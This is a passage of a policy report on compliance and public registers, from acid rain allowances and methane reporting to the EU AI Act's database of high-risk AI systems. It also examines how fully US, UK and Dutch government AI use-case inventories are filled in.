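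The incentive also depends on the price of an allowance. By 2012 allowances sold for less than a dollar because later pollution rules had forced deeper cuts and few plants needed to buy any. At that price, even the worst case in the table would cost under $200.

Giles puts compliance at over 99 percent, and EPA reported that no unit was out of compliance in 2005. These figures measure whether plants held enough allowances to cover their emissions, so they would mean little if the plants had estimated those emissions themselves.

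California tried something very similar in its Regional Clean Air Incentives Market and had a much harder time, as Giles acknowledges. It had continuous monitors, electronic reports and tough substitute values for missing data. But it covered many different kinds of plants, so the state couldn't use one method to calculate emissions, and early on the equipment malfunctioned. Officials ended up auditing every facility in person every year. Without automatic penalties, they also had to pursue violations case by case. The federal program had the advantage of regulating large, sophisticated companies with similar plants.

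### Giles's case for building compliance into rules

The general lesson Giles draws from the Acid Rain Program is that the people who write a rule should make compliance the default, so that obeying is easier than evading even if no inspector ever comes. For most rules with national data, she found serious violation rates of 25 percent or more, and for many important rules the rate among large facilities was 50 to 70 percent. A few inspectors can't correct violations on that scale across millions of sites. Most people in her field, she writes, believe that nearly all companies comply and that enforcement will deal with the rest, and the colleagues she asked usually guessed a serious violation rate of 5 to 10 percent.

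Giles's most persuasive evidence comes from the coal plants. Another program, New Source Review, requires owners to add modern pollution controls when they make major changes to an old plant. More than 70 percent of the largest coal-fired power companies seriously violated it, at the same kind of plants that complied almost perfectly with the acid rain rules, so corporate culture can't explain the difference in compliance. Giles blames the design of New Source Review. According to a symposium post in the Yale Journal on Regulation, officials have to decide case by case whether the program applies.

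The comparison has a weakness, however, because some of the difference in compliance must come from the difference in cost. A company could meet the acid rain rule by buying allowances, while complying with New Source Review could mean fitting equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Giles similarly notes that the owner of a South Korean ferry, which sank in 2014 carrying more than twice its permitted cargo, could not have made money within the limit.

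Giles's account of drinking water shows how suppliers could avoid a violation by taking more samples. A 1989 rule required them to test for coliform bacteria, which can indicate more dangerous contamination. A larger system broke the rule if more than 5 percent of its samples in a month tested positive. Three positives out of 40 samples, or 7.5 percent, was therefore a violation. But if the supplier took 20 more samples and all were clean, the rate fell to exactly 5 percent, which the rule allowed. Giles cites a study of Massachusetts by Bennear and colleagues, who estimated that such extra sampling hid almost a third of violations.

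A supplier could also not report at all. It had to tell its customers about a failed test within 14 days, but it could wait until the annual notice to disclose a missing report. The Acid Rain Program instead penalizes missing data by filling the gaps with substitute values. Coglianese (2023), in *Step Aside Chester Bowles*, compares these values to a parking garage charging a full day's fee to anyone who has lost the ticket.

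Coglianese, a law professor, praises the book and accepts its main argument, but he finds it odd to call compliance "the path of least resistance", because a rule is needed only where companies would rather do something else. He reads Giles as asking for rules that work like speed bumps, which slow drivers down even when no police are around.

Other reviewers had more reservations. The Regulatory Review's *The Next Generation of Regulatory Compliance* (2023) introduced a series of replies to the book. In one, *Next Generation Compliance and Evidence-Based Policy*, Jay Shimshack agreed that violations were rampant but wanted the new designs paired with traditional enforcement and formal evaluation. That seems right, because Giles reasons largely from eight case studies, which she chose because they had gone very well or very badly, and she agrees that no compliance program can succeed without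 enforcement.

Steinzor, in *Blind Spots in Environmental Enforcement*, was harsher and thought five blind spots undermined the book's credibility. One concerned the states, which Giles criticizes for keeping information from EPA. By Giles's figures, states reported to EPA only 29 percent of the monitoring and reporting violations they knew about in the drinking water program. Steinzor answered that generating information costs money and most states have little money. Electronic reporting might lower that cost, but someone still has to pay for the system and for people to read the reports.

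### Good compliance, bad numbers

Giles considers the federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program the gold standard for reporting. About 8,000 large emitters, including power plants, refineries and chemical plants, report their emissions each year. The program sets no limit on emissions. Companies file on a common electronic template that rejects incomplete forms, and they certify that their reports are true. EPA compares the reports with other data and contacts facilities that seem to be missing. It also publishes a list of the names and addresses of facilities that fail its checks or stop reporting without a valid reason. In an average year, fewer than 2 percent of facilities have been on the list.

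The program may also have reduced pollution. Giles cites a 2021 working paper by Yang, Muller and Liang in which some companies appeared to cut emissions after they had to report them, though increases at facilities that didn't have to report may have offset the cuts.

But a 98 percent compliance rate means only that companies filed reports and EPA found no unresolved fault in them. The figures could still be wrong, and for methane they often were. Methane, a powerful greenhouse gas and the main component of natural gas, escapes from wells, tanks, compressors and pipelines, few of which have anything like a chimney monitor. Operators have mostly estimated emissions by counting their equipment and multiplying by emission factors. EPA's national inventory, which also covers smaller sites, has relied heavily on the same approach.

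In *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (2018), Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues tested EPA's inventory against measurements. They scaled up ground readings from individual facilities to the whole country, then checked the results against aircraft observations over areas that produced about 30 percent of US gas. They estimated that the industry released 13 million metric tons of methane in 2015, which was 2.3 percent of the gas it produced and about 60 percent more than EPA's inventory showed.

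Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements*, relied much more on planes, combining 15 aerial campaigns over six regions that accounted for 52 percent of onshore oil production and 29 percent of gas production. Instruments on planes miss small leaks, so the researchers estimated those with simulations. Losses ranged from 0.75 percent of gas production in one region to 9.63 percent in another. The average was 2.95 percent, roughly three times the government's national estimate. The six regions aren't a random sample of the country, so the government's estimate could be off by less than a factor of three, but sampling is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

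*Modeling Methane Intensity of Oil and Gas Upstream Activities by Production Profile* (2024) reviews this literature and describes a 2022 study of US and Canadian oil and gas basins. The study used the satellite instrument TROPOMI and also found more methane than earlier inventories had.

### A few very large leaks

Most of the missing methane comes from a small number of sites. In 11 of the 15 campaigns that Sherwin and colleagues analyzed, between 0.05 and 1.66 percent of well sites produced at least half of well-site emissions. Typical causes are unlit flares and tank hatches stuck open. Alvarez and colleagues likewise thought the inventory was too low because its methods missed releases during abnormal operation.

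An emission factor can be far too low if a few sites emit much more than the rest. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 well sites leak 1 kilogram of methane an hour, and the other ten leak 200 kilograms each. The total is 2,990 kilograms an hour, or about 3 per site. An engineer who measures 20 sites at random has about an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of missing all ten large leaks. The factor would then be 1 kilogram an hour per site, a third of the true average, even though every measurement was correct.

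Many large leaks are also intermittent, and a single flight can't show whether a leak lasted an hour or a month. One flight is therefore poor evidence of an operator's annual total. The problem is smaller across thousands of sites, because the survey catches some leaks and misses others. Aerial surveys can therefore show that a registry is wrong overall without showing how to correct each entry. Giles doubts that conventional enforcement can work for methane, because there are over a million scattered sources and no reliable real-time monitoring.

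In 2022 Congress put a charge on excess methane, calculated from operators' reports. This made accurate reporting more important, but it also gave companies a financial reason to underreport. The charge was never put into practice. Congress passed a joint resolution against the 2024 rule that would have implemented it, and EPA lists the rule as no longer in effect.

### The plan to stop collecting the data

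On September 16, 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end greenhouse gas reporting for 46 source categories, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). EPA treated the one remaining category, oil and gas, separately, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*. EPA proposed to suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034, the year to which Congress had postponed the methane charge.

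EPA's greenhouse gas reporting program was easier to attack than its acid rain monitoring. Congress wrote the main elements of the Acid Rain Program into law, and companies needed the data to trade allowances. EPA set up greenhouse gas reporting by regulation, after a brief instruction in a spending bill, and could try to undo it with another regulation.

In February 2026 EPA moved the deadline for reports on 2025 from March 31 to October 30. The manufacturers' association had asked for the delay, which affected about 8,200 emitters. EPA expected to have finished the repeal by October, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). But the February rule changed only the date, and EPA left the rest of the proposal for later. The dispute was still going on in August, and by then the oil and gas industry was trying to weaken methane reporting while saving the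 federal system it relies on, according to *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026).

The delay alone kept new figures from users for seven months, and a repeal would deprive them of much more. EPA has used the reports to compile the national inventory, and outside groups use them to trace emissions to their sources, as the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) did in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*.

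Some businesses need the program too. Companies that store carbon dioxide underground can claim a federal tax credit, and the rules for claiming it depend on parts of the reporting program. Without the reports, those companies would need another way to prove how much they had stored. The Carbon Capture Coalition warned that the repeal would endanger billions of dollars of investment, according to NTD's *EPA Moves to Repeal Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reporting Rules*.

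## The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems

Under its AI Act of 2024, the EU is starting to require providers of high-risk AI systems to register them in an EU database before putting them on the market. It already requires registration before sale for chemicals. A provider develops a system and supplies it under its own name. The entries are descriptions and documents, so no instrument can check them the way a chimney monitor checks a power plant's reported emissions. Some entries record little more than the provider's opinion that its system isn't high-risk.

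### What goes into the database

An AI system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the AI Act. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, border control, justice and elections. AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a lift can also be high-risk, but it doesn't go into this database.

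*Article 49*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to register themselves and each system before they first supply it in the EU. Public bodies must also register their own use of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirms that other deployers don't have to. A city that screens benefit claims with a high-risk system must therefore register that use, while a bank can score loan applicants with one without registering.

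The table combines Article 49 with the current list of fields in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

| Registrant | Public entry | Restricted entry (policing, migration, borders) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, trade name, purpose, short description of inputs and operating logic, market status, countries, any outside assessor's certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Contact details, trade name, purpose, market status, countries |
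| Provider that considers its system not high-risk | Contact details, trade name, purpose, exemption relied on, market status | Contact details, trade name, purpose, market status |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection | Contact details, link to the provider's entry |

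The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public entries to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher should be able to analyze all of them together. The restricted entries are shorter, and only the Commission and certain national authorities can see them. Police forces can reasonably argue for some secrecy, because a suspect might learn how to evade a tool, but that doesn't explain why entries hidden from the public contain less information. Officials who supervise a border agency's system won't find its operating logic or a summary of its effects on fundamental rights in the database, although the public can read both for a system that a school uses.

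Systems for critical infrastructure don't appear in the EU database. Providers of safety components for road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity must instead register them at national level. Article 49 covers this in one sentence that doesn't specify any fields or require publication, so the national registers may differ a good deal.

Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act contain no procedure for companies to claim that a public field is confidential. The database collects little that a competitor could use, so the EU has mostly avoided the disputes over secrecy that burden the US chemical inventory. Even for a system's operating logic, providers need to give only a "basic and concise description".

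Each entry covers one system, listed under its trade name and any further reference that helps to identify it. No field records the AI model the system runs on. If researchers found a serious flaw in a model that 40 hiring tools used, they couldn't reliably find those tools by searching the database. (Developers of the most capable general-purpose models notify the Commission separately.) The database also won't show how widely a system is used, since private deployers don't register.

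### Providers that exempt themselves

Annex III is broad enough to include some fairly harmless software. A program that removes duplicate job applications is a recruitment tool, for instance, but it is unlikely to cost anyone a job. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider conclude that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must not materially influence the outcome of decisions, and its intended purpose must meet at least one of four conditions:

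- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The one exception is a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work.

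Nobody has to approve a provider's conclusion that its system is not high-risk. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on sale, show it to a national authority on request, and register the system. It then avoids most of the act's demanding requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

The exemption gives providers an obvious reason to describe their products modestly, much as REACH's lighter rules for intermediates do for chemical companies.

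### The attempt to abolish this registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for self-exempted systems as part of its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the act. Providers would still have had to document their assessments. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described ending registration as relief from a disproportionate burden, given that the systems pose no significant risk. But that assumes providers have classified their systems correctly, and officials need some way to find providers that haven't.

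The EU's data protection authorities raised roughly this objection in a joint opinion, warning that the change would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to claim undeserved exemptions to escape public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also thought it would make products harder for prospective customers to vet, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

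*Transparency isn't red tape, it's accountability*, a campaign post on behalf of the digital rights network EDRi and 60 other groups, put the saving at only €100 per company. If that is right, the burden was hardly disproportionate. Such a small saving also suggests that an entry takes little work to prepare, so readers should not expect to learn much from one.

Industry largely welcomed the proposal, while some legislators and civil society groups called it a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. In May 2026 negotiators restored the registration requirement but reduced the details to be submitted, as Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* reported, and the amendment became law in July. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance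 and public accountability" but says the requirements should be more proportionate.

The amendment removed two of the nine fields. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* still shows their wording:

- "a short summary of the grounds" for considering the system not high-risk;
- the member states where the provider has put the system on the market or made it available.

Without the summary, the public can see which exemption a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies. Officials have to choose which assessments to request without seeing any of the reasoning. Having to publish their reasons might also have led providers to examine them more carefully, just as written substantiation seems to deter secrecy claims in the US pollution register. The case for deleting the summary is that it duplicated a document the authorities can request, and that many providers would have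 written something uninformative. However, a short summary would have taken little extra work, because providers have to write the full assessment regardless.

Deleting the country field is harder to defend. The provider of a self-exempted system normally knows where it sells the system, and an Irish official who wants to check the self-exempted hiring tools on the Irish market can no longer filter the database to find them.

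The drafters also overlooked a cross-reference in Article 49, which still lists the deleted country field among the fields for restricted entries. That list never included the field for the exemption itself, so a company that sells a self-exempted tool to the police doesn't have to record which exemption it is using, even in an entry that only officials can see.

### New dates and an unfinished database

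According to the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's website for legal texts, the July amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Only the first date affects the database.

But the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, and the registration duty is in Section 5. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* concludes that the duty "formally remains applicable" from the original date of 2 August 2026. A company could reply that the definition of a high-risk system is in Section 1, so until December 2027 the act doesn't classify any system as high-risk and there is nothing to register. That reading is probably more sensible, though the drafters could have prevented the dispute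 by postponing Section 5 as well.

Companies also have nowhere to register yet. Henning (2026) reported in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission would not establish the database until the second half of 2027. The front page of a trial version, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, already describes it as the official database but is labelled "POC", presumably for proof of concept. If the Commission keeps to its schedule, providers will have a few months at most to get used to the real database.

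The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on classification, which CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* described as a second missed deadline. A draft followed later in 2026. National authorities must use the guidelines, along with the four conditions, when they decide whether a provider has wrongly exempted itself. A provider that relies on the draft risks having its product treated differently under the final version.

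If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, the act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the exemption for existing systems creates an incentive to release the riskiest systems early, because they face the most obligations.

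Europe's old chemical rules favored existing products in much the same way. The effect may fade sooner with AI, since companies update software far more often than chemical makers change a molecule. But each provider will make the first judgement about whether an update is significant, and some will presumably delay improvements to keep their updates from counting as significant.

### A CV-ranking tool

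Suppose a company with 60 employees and €20 million in annual turnover launches a recruitment tool in January 2028. The tool reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and shows recruiters a ranked list. The company considers this a narrow preparatory task, because a recruiter always makes the final choice.

Annex III covers recruitment systems, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the tool is high-risk unless the exemption applies. The company relies on the fourth condition, preparation for an assessment, but its argument has two weaknesses. First, a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the first 30, in which case the ranking has in effect rejected the other 370. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a system not materially influence the outcome. Second, the tool scores people on how well they are likely to do a job,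 which is almost certainly profiling, and profiling rules out the exemption. A tool that only converted CVs to a common format would be much more likely to qualify.

The company nevertheless documents its assessment and registers. It describes the tool's purpose as "organizes applications for review by recruiters" and claims the exemption for preparatory tasks. Both statements are defensible, and neither mentions ranking. The company doesn't have to give its reasons or list the countries where it sells the tool. It can begin selling once it has registered.

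An authority may never find out. If the company had accepted that the tool was high-risk, employers would have had to tell applicants about it. Employers who trust the exemption won't tell them, so rejected applicants, the people most likely to complain, may not know that a machine ranked them. A journalist, a competitor or a works council might raise the issue instead, or an official might become curious while browsing the hiring tools in the database.

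Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a self-exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it. The company's own marketing could be useful evidence, because the act's definition of intended purpose includes what a provider says in "promotional or sales materials" (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A website that promises to "find your best hire in seconds" would undermine the modest description in the database.

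If the authority finds that the tool is high-risk, it sets a deadline for the company to comply. If employers also use the tool in other member states, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. It now has to find out about such use from the company or by other means.

Article 80 provides for a fine if the company misses the deadline or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules. If the company misses the deadline, the authority can also restrict the tool or take it off the market. A company that made an honest mistake, or can plausibly say it did, and then fixes the problem in time may pay nothing under this procedure. The company's internal assessment will probably decide whether the mistake is judged to be honest, and a careful company will have written the assessment with that in mind.

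The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. For this company, the maximum is €600,000. If it gave misleading answers to the authority's questions, it could face a further fine of up to 1 percent of turnover, which is €200,000.

Even the maximum fine may not deter such a company. If authorities caught and fully fined one in 50, the fines would average €12,000 per company, probably much less than the cost of meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. Losing the product might worry the company more, especially if its customers are large employers who would have to explain what happened.

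If the company had launched the tool in November 2027 instead, the transition rule would have protected it. At least for sales to private employers, an authority would first have had to show that the design had changed significantly since the rules took effect.

### Who checks an entry, and what a wrong one costs

The provider enters the data itself, and the Commission runs the database and offers technical support. Registrants have to prove their identity, but Articles 49 and 71 don't require anyone to review an entry's content before or after publication. National authorities can use the database to "perform appropriate checks" on systems that providers have themselves classified as not high-risk, but unlike the EU's chemicals agency, they don't have to carry out a minimum number.

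A provider that acknowledges its system is high-risk must supply more evidence with its entry, including a declaration that the system meets the act's requirements. But for most uses in Annex III, the provider also carries out the assessment behind that declaration. Of the systems in that annex, only biometric ones may need a certificate from an outside body.

Penalties depend partly on which kind of entry is missing or wrong.

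| Failure | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|
| Not registering a high-risk system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Misclassifying a system to avoid the rules | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Misleading an authority in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
| Not registering a self-exempted system | Set by each member state |

The last row shows a weakness in the design. Article 99 of the act applies the 3 percent fine to a list of specific duties, which includes registering high-risk systems but not self-exempted ones. Each member state must set its own penalty for failing to register a self-exempted system. A provider that exempts itself and never registers would therefore not appear in the database, and could face a large fine in one member state and a token one in another.

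The penalties barely cover false statements either. The fine for misleading information doesn't apply to database entries, because they aren't replies to a request. An authority could try to treat a false entry for a high-risk system as a failure to register properly, but Article 99 doesn't mention that case.

The July amendment closed these gaps for some companies. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can fine these providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for breaking any applicable provision of the act, including those Article 99 omits. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on providers that refuse to cooperate.

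A large AI developer that sold a hiring tool built on its own model would therefore risk that fine if it claimed the exemption and didn't register. If the 60-person company built the same tool on someone else's model, it would face whatever its national parliament had decided. The amendment also reduced the maximum fine for somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, so the lower of the two figures now applies to them too. For one with €100 million in turnover, the maximum fine for not registering a high-risk system fell from €15 million to €3 million.

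## Public registers of algorithms used by governments

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems isn't open yet, but several governments have published lists of the AI systems they use for years. Those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands are good evidence of how AI registries fill up in practice. The registrants are all public bodies, which don't risk losing sales by filing but aren't fined for failing to file.

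### Who must list what

President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI in December 2020, and Congress made this a legal requirement two years later. The White House budget office, OMB, runs the inventory. Each entry covers a "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. The form has up to 23 fields, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its supplier and the data behind it. Nine more fields, on topics such as testing, monitoring and appeals, apply to deployed uses that the agency considers "high-impact".

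The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't file entries. Other agencies can leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research, and can report 20 everyday uses collectively, such as drafting documents and unlocking phones by face. They can also withhold an entry from the public on grounds allowed by freedom of information law, such as protecting suppliers' trade secrets, but OMB expressly forbids secrecy "to prevent embarrassment". When they withhold an entry, they must still publish the fields they can.

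Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 through government policy rather than statute. Each record describes an "algorithmic tool", which the *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines as a product, application or device that uses complex algorithms to support or solve a specific problem. The template has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed tier for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Reporting became mandatory for central departments and their associated public bodies in 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, published on the OECD's AI policy site. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, and organizations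 can withhold sensitive details.

The Dutch Algorithm Register covers algorithms whether or not they count as AI. One entry describes a simple decision tree that helps the healthcare inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. Entries show the algorithm's category, any impact assessment, whether it is in use and the date of the last change. Ministries sort their algorithms into high-risk (category A), "impactful" (B) and the rest (C).

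In a motion in the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, members complained that the register wasn't binding and that many algorithms were missing. In July 2023 the ministries agreed to bring it up to date in 2025 and to include at least the high-risk algorithms, according to the health ministry memo *Planning en voortgang Algoritmeregister impactvolle algoritmen* (Ministerie van VWS, 2025). The agreement is a political promise, so an organization can leave an algorithm out without claiming an exemption.

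### How many entries there are

| Register | Earlier counts | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,241 for 2022 (888 of them public), about 700 for 2023, about 2,100 for 2024 | 3,611 for 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 6 in January 2023, 33 in January 2025 | 125 in early 2026 |
| Netherlands | 1,034 in July 2025, 1,306 in December 2025 | 1,450 in June 2026 |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest US total and puts the year's growth at 105 percent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent. They used different totals for 2024, and the lower total, 1,757, was probably an early count. The first combined list for 2024 lacked the departments of Transportation and Education, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024).

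Comparing the three countries' totals makes little sense because nearly 60 percent of the US entries with a known stage are pilots or projects that agencies haven't deployed, while the British rule leaves out most back-office software. Even within one country, the counts partly reflect how much effort each body puts into reporting. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 13 algorithms for Asten, a Dutch town of about 17,000 people, and two for Breda, which is more than ten times as large. Maastricht has joined the register but hasn't published any.

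### When a changed rule looks like growth

NASA reported 390 AI uses for 2022, more than any other agency, then 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. The 2025 count included research projects that NASA had previously left out. A NASA spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

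The exemption for research is hard to apply. An agency may omit basic and applied research, but not research meant to produce an AI application for its own use, and a planetary rover that picks out interesting rocks could fit either category. In the 2022 inventories, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted 277 research entries from nine agencies, including NASA, as mistakes. Three years later, NASA described its research entries as more comprehensive reporting.

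NASA's change accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase in 2025. Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 50 percent instead of 69.

The meaning of "AI" has also changed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists six definitions used across the federal government, two of them in different statutes. Tax officials told GAO that OMB's instructions required agencies to list every regression model in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024. Many offices used regression, a standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from others, long before anyone called it AI. An agency could therefore list fewer systems in 2024 while still using all the same ones. The Dutch register mostly avoids the question of what counts as AI by accepting plain decision rules, though officials still have to judge which ones are "impactful".

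Agencies also disagree about what counts as one entry. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units then used it to choose whom to audit for noncompliance. The IRS listed these uses as one entry because their goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry its own risks. GAO has the better argument if the purpose is to protect taxpayers, but separate entries would make it harder to find every use of a faulty tool unless they were linked. The Dutch tax authority has also combined entries. It had dealt with 39 of its 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 entries as a result, according to a letter in the Tweede Kamer's papers.

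### What auditors found

For its 2023 report, GAO compared the inventories of 20 agencies with the official template, tested them electronically for gaps and duplicates, and questioned officials. Only five agencies had supplied full information on every entry. The other 15 had gaps or errors:

- 346 entries did not give the project's stage, and 151 gave an answer that wasn't among the options (the Department of Veterans Affairs had written "FDA approved");
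- four agencies had listed some uses twice;
- the State Department withdrew 15 entries because they turned out not to be AI.

This method is good at finding bad entries but not at finding omitted ones. The Small Business Administration had told GAO that it had no AI uses, and the 2023 report recorded that answer. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, reported that the agency had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Agency officials had looked for AI only in the office of the chief information officer.

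In late 2022, Stanford researchers could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40 percent of 45 requirements in three federal AI policies, according to *Bureaucratic Challenge AI*. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published an inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The researchers relied on public information, so they may have missed inventories that agencies filed privately with OMB.

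The most thorough audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers a single agency. It found problems with 62 of the 126 active entries in the IRS's internal inventory as of June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries omitted the expected benefit, and nearly a tenth omitted the project's status or stage.

GAO also read documents and interviewed the responsible officials to look for uses that the IRS had left out. It found that the list omitted AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, as well as tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The investigators later said they would submit seven more entries.

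Much of the inventory's growth came from projects that were reported late. The IRS reported 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 less than three years later, but 43 of the projects it added had started before the first report, though some may have been exempt from reporting at the time. One tool for spotting possible insider threats took from November 2022 to June 2025 to appear in the inventory.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found 13 AI uses that the department had documented at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The department also didn't verify whether the projects in its AI inventory were correctly described as AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined two cybersecurity entries and found that one was not AI.

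Britain's register was almost empty for its first three years. In November 2024 The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the government said registration would become mandatory. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. The government then promised to publish, by the end of the year, a record of every tool covered by the rules that its departments had identified by March 2025. It met the target, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. But the departments had drawn up the list of tools to publish, and the promise did not cover their associated public bodies, so it is hard to tell from the 125 records how many tools are missing.

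The Netherlands Court of Audit tested the Dutch register by asking government organizations which AI systems they had and then looking for those systems in the register. In its October 2024 report, *Focus op AI bij de Rijksoverheid*, 70 organizations reported 433 systems, of which only about 5 percent were in the register. Some were experiments that didn't belong there, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main explanation.

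A search within the Dutch enterprise agency had a similar result. The agency had published four algorithms when it set up a task force, which identified 38. The agency then published nine of these, according to a 2025 letter in the Tweede Kamer's papers. Only five of the nine were in the two higher categories, so many of the rest were probably minor.

### Why entries go missing

Often nobody is clearly responsible for the register. The US Small Business Administration had an internal inventory of 21 AI uses in 2024 and promised on its website to publish one by December. It missed that deadline, and officials couldn't tell the Government Accountability Office why, because the staff who handled the inventory had left and nobody had documented their decisions. In February 2026 the agency was still deciding who should do the work. It published its first inventory in March, with seven entries.

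The IRS team in charge of the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. IRS officials told GAO that they would rather have an incomplete entry than none. That is a sensible choice for a small team, because a name and a contact person at least let someone ask questions later. The Dutch social affairs ministry (Ministerie van SZW) also cited limited resources, telling parliament in a letter that registration competes for scarce technical staff with other work, such as modernizing old computer systems.

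Suppliers are another cause, partly because they build so much of what governments use. Among the US entries that Brookings could analyze, contractors had helped to develop 72 percent of the systems in full use. Trade secrets can limit what an agency publishes about a product, and an agency can't record AI even internally if it doesn't know it has bought it. Officials who manage a contract may not know what the product contains. Those responsible for the ID.me contract told GAO they hadn't known the company was using AI. By May 2025 the IRS had not searched the thousands of documents in its existing contracts for similar cases. A search for the term "AI" would miss some, since contracts tend to specify the result the agency wants rather than the technology. OMB now tells agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI where appropriate.

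Security accounts for more of the gap between internal and public lists. The IRS could leave 65 of its 126 entries out of public reports because they were sensitive or exempt research. Its criminal investigators also kept tools off the internal list, partly because they worried that colleagues outside law enforcement would see them. GAO suggested that they file a brief entry for each tool in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate one. The officials who oversee AI would then know that a tool exists without learning how investigators use it.

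None of the three systems fines a public body for failing to file, and a fine would mostly move public money from one account to another. Deadlines that somebody checks seem to work better. The IRS made sure key fields were complete when OMB's reporting dates were close. The number of British records almost quadrupled in about a year after the government committed to a date. Dutch entries rose by 40 percent between July 2025 and June 2026, after members of parliament passed several motions and asked each ministry for a plan.

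Officials tend to do only what the deadline requires. The Dutch infrastructure ministry told each of its divisions to register all high-risk algorithms and at least one impactful algorithm in 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer papers. The divisions could leave their other impactful algorithms until 2026.

### The label that brings extra duties

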